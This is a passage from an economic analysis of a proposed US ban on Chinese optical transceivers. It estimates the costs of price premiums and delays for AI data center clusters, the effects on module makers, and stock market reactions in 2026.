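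Replacement would cost about $12 billion in total, more than twice as much as the Huawei program but only 1.3 times the original price of the equipment. Nearly all of the money would go on new modules. Supply would be a bigger obstacle than cost, since manufacturers worldwide shipped fewer than 20 million fast modules in the first quarter of 2026.

The Huawei comparison therefore only partly supports the hawks' case. Dependence on Chinese transceivers is much larger in dollars, as Cignal AI points out, but it is also easier to reverse because operators replace modules anyway when they move to a faster generation.

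### Paying more for new modules

Hyperscalers negotiate transceiver prices privately, and reliable public contract prices for 800G and 1.6T modules are hard to find. Two clues suggest how much more a non-Chinese module costs.

Counterpoint Research's market shares by revenue and by units imply that the average module from non-Chinese makers sold for 25 to 33% more than the average Chinese one in 2025. The difference for identical modules must be smaller, since Chinese makers sell more of the slower, cheaper ones.

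A networking vendor told Fierce Network that customers expect to pay 5 to 7% extra for American-made equipment, while manufacturers expect the premium to be closer to 25%. A module that Coherent or Fabrinet makes in Asia would presumably carry a smaller premium than one made in Texas.

Premiums of 10, 20 and 30% therefore cover the plausible range. Innolight sells about $1.6 billion of modules a quarter to US hyperscalers, by the earlier estimate from Cignal AI's figures, or $6.4 billion a year. If the hyperscalers replaced all of them at a 20% premium, the extra cost would be

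$6.4 billion × 20% = $1.28 billion a year.

Here is the same sum for both versions of the ban. It is an illustration, not a forecast, and it holds purchases at their level in early 2026:

| Version of the ban | Innolight modules replaced, per year | Extra cost at 10% | At 20% | At 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All new models, half of purchases affected | $3.2 billion | $320 million | $640 million | $960 million |
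| All new models, all purchases affected | $6.4 billion | $640 million | $1.28 billion | $1.92 billion |
| 3.2T only, before 2028 | Almost none | About $0 | About $0 | About $0 |
| 3.2T only, 2028 | $1.4 billion | $140 million | $270 million | $410 million |
| 3.2T only, 2030 | $3.6 billion | $360 million | $710 million | $1.07 billion |

The 3.2T rows use the Frost & Sullivan shares given earlier, 21% for 2028 and 56% for 2030. The cost of a ban on all new models would also start near zero, because operators could keep buying models that are already approved. It would reach the amount in the "half" row only after Chinese makers had revised or replaced many of their current designs.

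Frost & Sullivan expects the market to be 3.4 times as large in 2030 as in 2026. If Innolight's American sales grew at that rate, a 20% premium under the 3.2T version would cost about $2.4 billion in 2030, more than any figure in the table. The higher threshold therefore mostly postpones the cost, but the delay is still valuable because with several years' notice other makers might build enough factories to bring the premium down.

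The table leaves out Eoptolink and the smaller Chinese makers. Including Eoptolink would raise the starting figure from $1.6 billion to about $2.3 billion a quarter, and every cost would rise with it. Innolight's total revenue grew by 43% between the first and third quarters of 2026, so the current figures are probably even higher.

A shortage could cost operators more than the table shows, because it would raise the price of every module, including those they already buy from Coherent. American buyers spent perhaps $4.2 billion on data center optics from Chinese and other makers in the first quarter. At that rate, a 20% price increase would add $3.4 billion a year. Most of this would be a transfer from cloud companies such as Amazon to module makers and their suppliers, so it would not necessarily be a loss to the American economy.

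The Trump administration explicitly excluded optical transceivers from its 2025 tariffs, according to Cignal AI, which treats the exclusion as a reason to doubt that the ban will happen. Tariffs would have made Chinese modules more expensive, so the exclusion is decent evidence that officials cared about the cost of data centers in 2025. It is weaker evidence of what a different agency plans a year later.

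A tariff would limit how much extra buyers pay for replacements, which a ban would not. With a 25% tariff on Innolight's modules, no operator would have reason to pay more than 25% extra for an equivalent from another maker, and operators who couldn't find an equivalent could pay the tariff and keep building. However, the two vendors who spoke to Fierce Network wanted incentives rather than tariffs. One praised the federal government's $42.5 billion broadband program, which requires some American-made equipment but assured manufacturers that customers would pay more for it.

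### Leaving chips idle

The cost of waiting depends mainly on the chips. The calculation below is for a GB200 cluster that the Foundation for American Innovation says needs nearly 18,500 transceivers. The cluster very likely has 4,608 GPUs. NVIDIA's Jensen Huang told CNBC in March 2024 that a chip of this generation would cost $30,000 to $40,000. The calculation is based on a price of $35,000 and the assumptions that the owner writes the chips off over five years and could rent them out for $3 an hour each.

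| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Transceivers | 18,500 × $385 | $7.1 million |
| A 20% premium on all of them | $7.1 million × 20% | $1.4 million |
| GPUs | 4,608 × $35,000 | $161 million |
| GPUs idle for a quarter, as lost value | $161 million ÷ 20 quarters | $8.1 million |
| GPUs idle for a quarter, as lost rent | 4,608 × 2,190 hours × $3 | $30 million |

The transceivers cost about 4% as much as the chips they connect. A 20% premium on every transceiver would therefore add less than 1% of the chips' cost to a data center project, too little to make a company cancel it.

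A delay is far more expensive. Idle chips lose value as newer ones arrive, and this cluster would lose about $89,000 a day. At that rate, a 16-day delay would cost as much as the 20% premium. Measured by lost rent instead, a delay of just over four days would cost that much. An operator should usually pay 50% more for modules if that means getting them immediately.

Module prices affect these results more than chip prices do, because $385 is an average that includes cheap 400G models. At a deliberately high price of $1,000 a module, the transceivers would cost $18.5 million and the premium would be $3.7 million. A delay would then cost the operator as much as the premium after about six weeks of lost value or 11 days of lost rent. A full quarter's delay would still cost more than the premium.

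The Next Web goes further and writes that a few months of delay would cost far more than the components. This is true if the cost is measured as lost rent, which is four times the price of the transceivers at $385 each. The chips' loss in value over one quarter is only slightly more than the price of the transceivers at $385 each, and less than half their price at $1,000 each. Counterpoint Research expects delays of several quarters, which would make the claim true on almost any assumptions.

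The table also leaves out what an operator pays for the building, the power contract and the staff while waiting. But lost rent overstates the operator's loss, because idle chips use little electricity.

The chips wouldn't necessarily be idle, either. The 72 GPUs in a GB200 rack communicate over copper, so an operator short of modules could run each rack separately on smaller jobs, such as answering users' questions with a trained model. It would still need modules for storage and outside connections, but by the earlier count those are less than a fifth of the total. An operator could also build the network with fewer links between the upper switches and accept slower training.

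Under the two versions of the ban, the sums for this cluster come out as follows:

| Version of the ban | Higher prices, at 20% | One quarter's delay |
|---|---|---|
| All new models, while approved Chinese modules are available | Little or nothing | $0 |
| All new models, once approved Chinese modules have run out | Up to $1.4 million | $8 million to $30 million |
| 3.2T only | $0 | $0 |

A GB200 cluster uses 400G and 800G modules, so a ban on 3.2T modules would not affect it. A ban on all new models would affect it only if Chinese makers stopped producing the approved versions. Newer clusters that rely on 1.6T modules are more exposed.

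An operator building a cluster around 3.2T modules in 2028 would face the same choice between waiting and paying more if it couldn't find a non-Chinese supplier. It could also use pairs of 1.6T modules instead, if it planned the switches that way from the start.

### Would the buildout stop?

John Miller of the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) warned that a ban could halt the buildout, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. The cluster sum gives his warning some support, because the lack of a cheap part can hold up a very expensive machine. But Miller was worried about chips that cloud companies have already bought, and those work with modules that would probably stay on sale, so the chips most at risk are ones that nobody has bought yet.

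Even a much harsher ban, one that removed every Chinese module from the American market overnight, would probably not stop construction completely. By the earlier estimate, Chinese companies account for about 55% of American spending on data center optics, so 45% of the supply by value would remain. If the other makers also diverted everything they sell elsewhere to American customers, that would rise to about 74%. The shortage would be worse for the fastest modules, because Innolight and Eoptolink have at least 57% of the market outside China. Construction of AI clusters might fall by half or more, which would be a disaster for the industry.

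Such a collapse would still be very expensive. Innolight sells US hyperscalers about four million modules a quarter for $1.6 billion, enough for a million GPUs. If all those GPUs sat idle for a quarter, their owners would lose $1.8 billion in value or $6.6 billion in rent. A 10% shortfall would idle 100,000 GPUs and cost $175 million to $660 million. It could therefore cost as much as a 20% price increase on all the modules, which would add $320 million a quarter.

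The same 10% shortfall under the 3.2T version would cost nothing before 2028. In 2028 it would affect roughly a fifth as many chips and cost $37 million to $140 million a quarter, at early 2026 volumes.

One of Fierce Network's vendors went further than Miller, predicting that "virtually nothing" would get built in the United States. That might be true if the FCC barred all foreign-made modules, granted no exemptions and withdrew existing approvals, but Reuters's sources described nothing so severe. The second vendor expected either slower construction or more expensive transceivers.

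Independent forecasts are closer to the second vendor's. Cignal AI expects prices and lead times to rise and the buildout to slow. TrendForce warns that moving quickly could widen supply gaps, according to I-Connect007. Neither firm estimates the size of the slowdown, and Cignal AI didn't change its market forecast in August because it wasn't convinced the ban was real.

Smaller cloud companies, broadband providers and mobile networks might run short of transceivers first, because hyperscalers can outbid them and sign contracts years ahead. One vendor told Fierce Network that the same thing had already happened with memory chips. Amazon and Google have lobbied against the ban, but they may be better placed to cope with it than most of their competitors.

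### What module makers could lose or gain

Innolight has by far the most revenue at risk. If the United States still accounted for about 62% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, its US sales that quarter were roughly $2.6 billion, a rate of more than $10 billion a year. Eoptolink sold at least 12 billion yuan ($1.7 billion) in North America in 2025, and the company has grown since.

A ban on all new models would reduce this income gradually. A 3.2T ban would cost them almost nothing until 2028. If 21% of Innolight's US sales were then in the banned category, it would lose about $2.2 billion a year at its current sales level, and more if the market grew as expected.

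JPMorgan estimated in August that a ban could create an opportunity of about $10 billion for American suppliers, according to a 第一财经 article carried by 凤凰网. The article doesn't say what period the estimate covers. If it is an annual figure, it is close to Innolight's current US sales and amounts to $2.5 billion a quarter, slightly more than Coherent's entire current quarterly revenue. Replacing most of the Chinese volume would probably take two to four years, so the estimate probably describes the total sales at stake more than what American companies could win soon.

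Citi named Coherent, Lumentum and Fabrinet as the likely winners. Fabrinet manufactures in Thailand, so the benefits could go to factories there rather than to American workers, unless the exemptions came with conditions about moving production.

American chip and laser companies supply both Chinese module makers and their competitors. By the earlier estimate, chip suppliers receive roughly a quarter of what hyperscalers pay for Innolight modules, or about $400 million every three months. Broadcom and Marvell would keep most of their share of that if Coherent or Fabrinet made the same modules with the same chips, but would lose those sales if nobody made the modules. Investors probably expected the orders to move to other module makers, which would explain why Marvell's shares rose on news of a ban on some of its largest customers, a reaction The Next Web found puzzling.

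Manufacturers that wanted to build in the United States would have to spend heavily before they earned anything. Vendors cited by Fierce Network mentioned the cost of factories, training, and either shipping in parts or persuading suppliers to move. They thought that building a factory would take two to three years if rushed, and a full domestic supply chain perhaps five to ten.

The disagreement over premiums would make that investment risky. On $1.6 billion of modules a quarter, the 6% premium customers expect to pay comes to $96 million, about $300 million less than the $400 million manufacturers expect to need at a 25% premium. If a later administration let Innolight back in, an American factory with costs 25% higher would struggle to keep its orders. One vendor feared that companies would have to build in the United States and then be priced out.

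### What share prices suggest

Share prices are a poor guide to what a ban would cost. When Reuters revealed the draft, shares in American optics companies rose and shares in Chinese ones fell, as expected, but later moves fit the news badly.

| Date in 2026 | News | American shares | Chinese shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 August | Reuters reveals the draft | Applied Optoelectronics +18%, Coherent +11%, Lumentum +7% | Innolight −7.3%, Eoptolink −5.3% |
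| 24 August | Chinese media report ITI's letter opposing a ban | – | TFC down over 8%, Innolight and Eoptolink down over 7% in morning trading |
| 28 September | First trading day in China after the Senate bill | – | Innolight, Eoptolink and TFC lose over 170 billion yuan in total |
| 18 November | Reuters reports that the measure is moving ahead | Coherent +2.2%, Lumentum +1.5% | – |

The American figures for August come from the Reuters story carried by Aaj News, but they varied with the time of day. *Optical component stocks rally on proposed U.S. ban on Chinese tech* (2026) reported gains of 13% for Coherent, 11% for Lumentum and 8% for Corning, which makes optical fiber. Applied Optoelectronics gained the most in the Reuters account. It is also the smallest of the three module makers, so a few large orders would affect its business more.

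In China, Innolight's shares opened nearly 14% down on 5 August, recovered to about 4% down and closed 7.3% lower. Trading in the shares reached 67.5 billion yuan, a record for the company. The closing losses at Innolight and Eoptolink erased most, but not all, of their gains from the day before, according to 第一财经. Reuters' *China AI hardware stocks slump after news US plans to ban imports* (2026) describes market confidence as already shaky after an earlier "savage sell-off". Li (2026), in *Chinese optical suppliers confront FCC threat after US$19.1B sell-off*, puts the total loss for Chinese optical suppliers at $19.1 billion.

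金融界's *CPO概念全线下挫，天孚通信跌超8%，新易盛跌超7%，ITI敦促FCC勿限光模块* (2026) connects the fall in share prices on 24 August with a letter from a powerful American lobby opposing a ban. A general sell-off seems a better explanation, because the letter should have reassured investors if they were mainly worried about a ban. It may also have reminded them that the threat was real.

September's fall in share prices is even harder to explain by lost sales. Innolight, Eoptolink and TFC lost about $25 billion of market value in one day, more than the August sell-off, over a bill that would not apply to commercial data centers. The loss was more than twice what Innolight earns from American customers in a year. 虎嗅网 attributes the fall to investors taking profits after a holiday on shares that had risen a lot and that many funds already owned.

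By 18 November, investors had known about the draft ban for three months, and the only news was that it had survived the lobbying. The small share gains that day, reported by AsiaOne, therefore don't necessarily mean that investors thought the ban had become less important. Lumentum's shares were also responding to Marvell's plan to buy the company, announced on 2 November, so Coherent's are a better guide to the ban's effect. They rose 2.2%, about a fifth of their gain in August.
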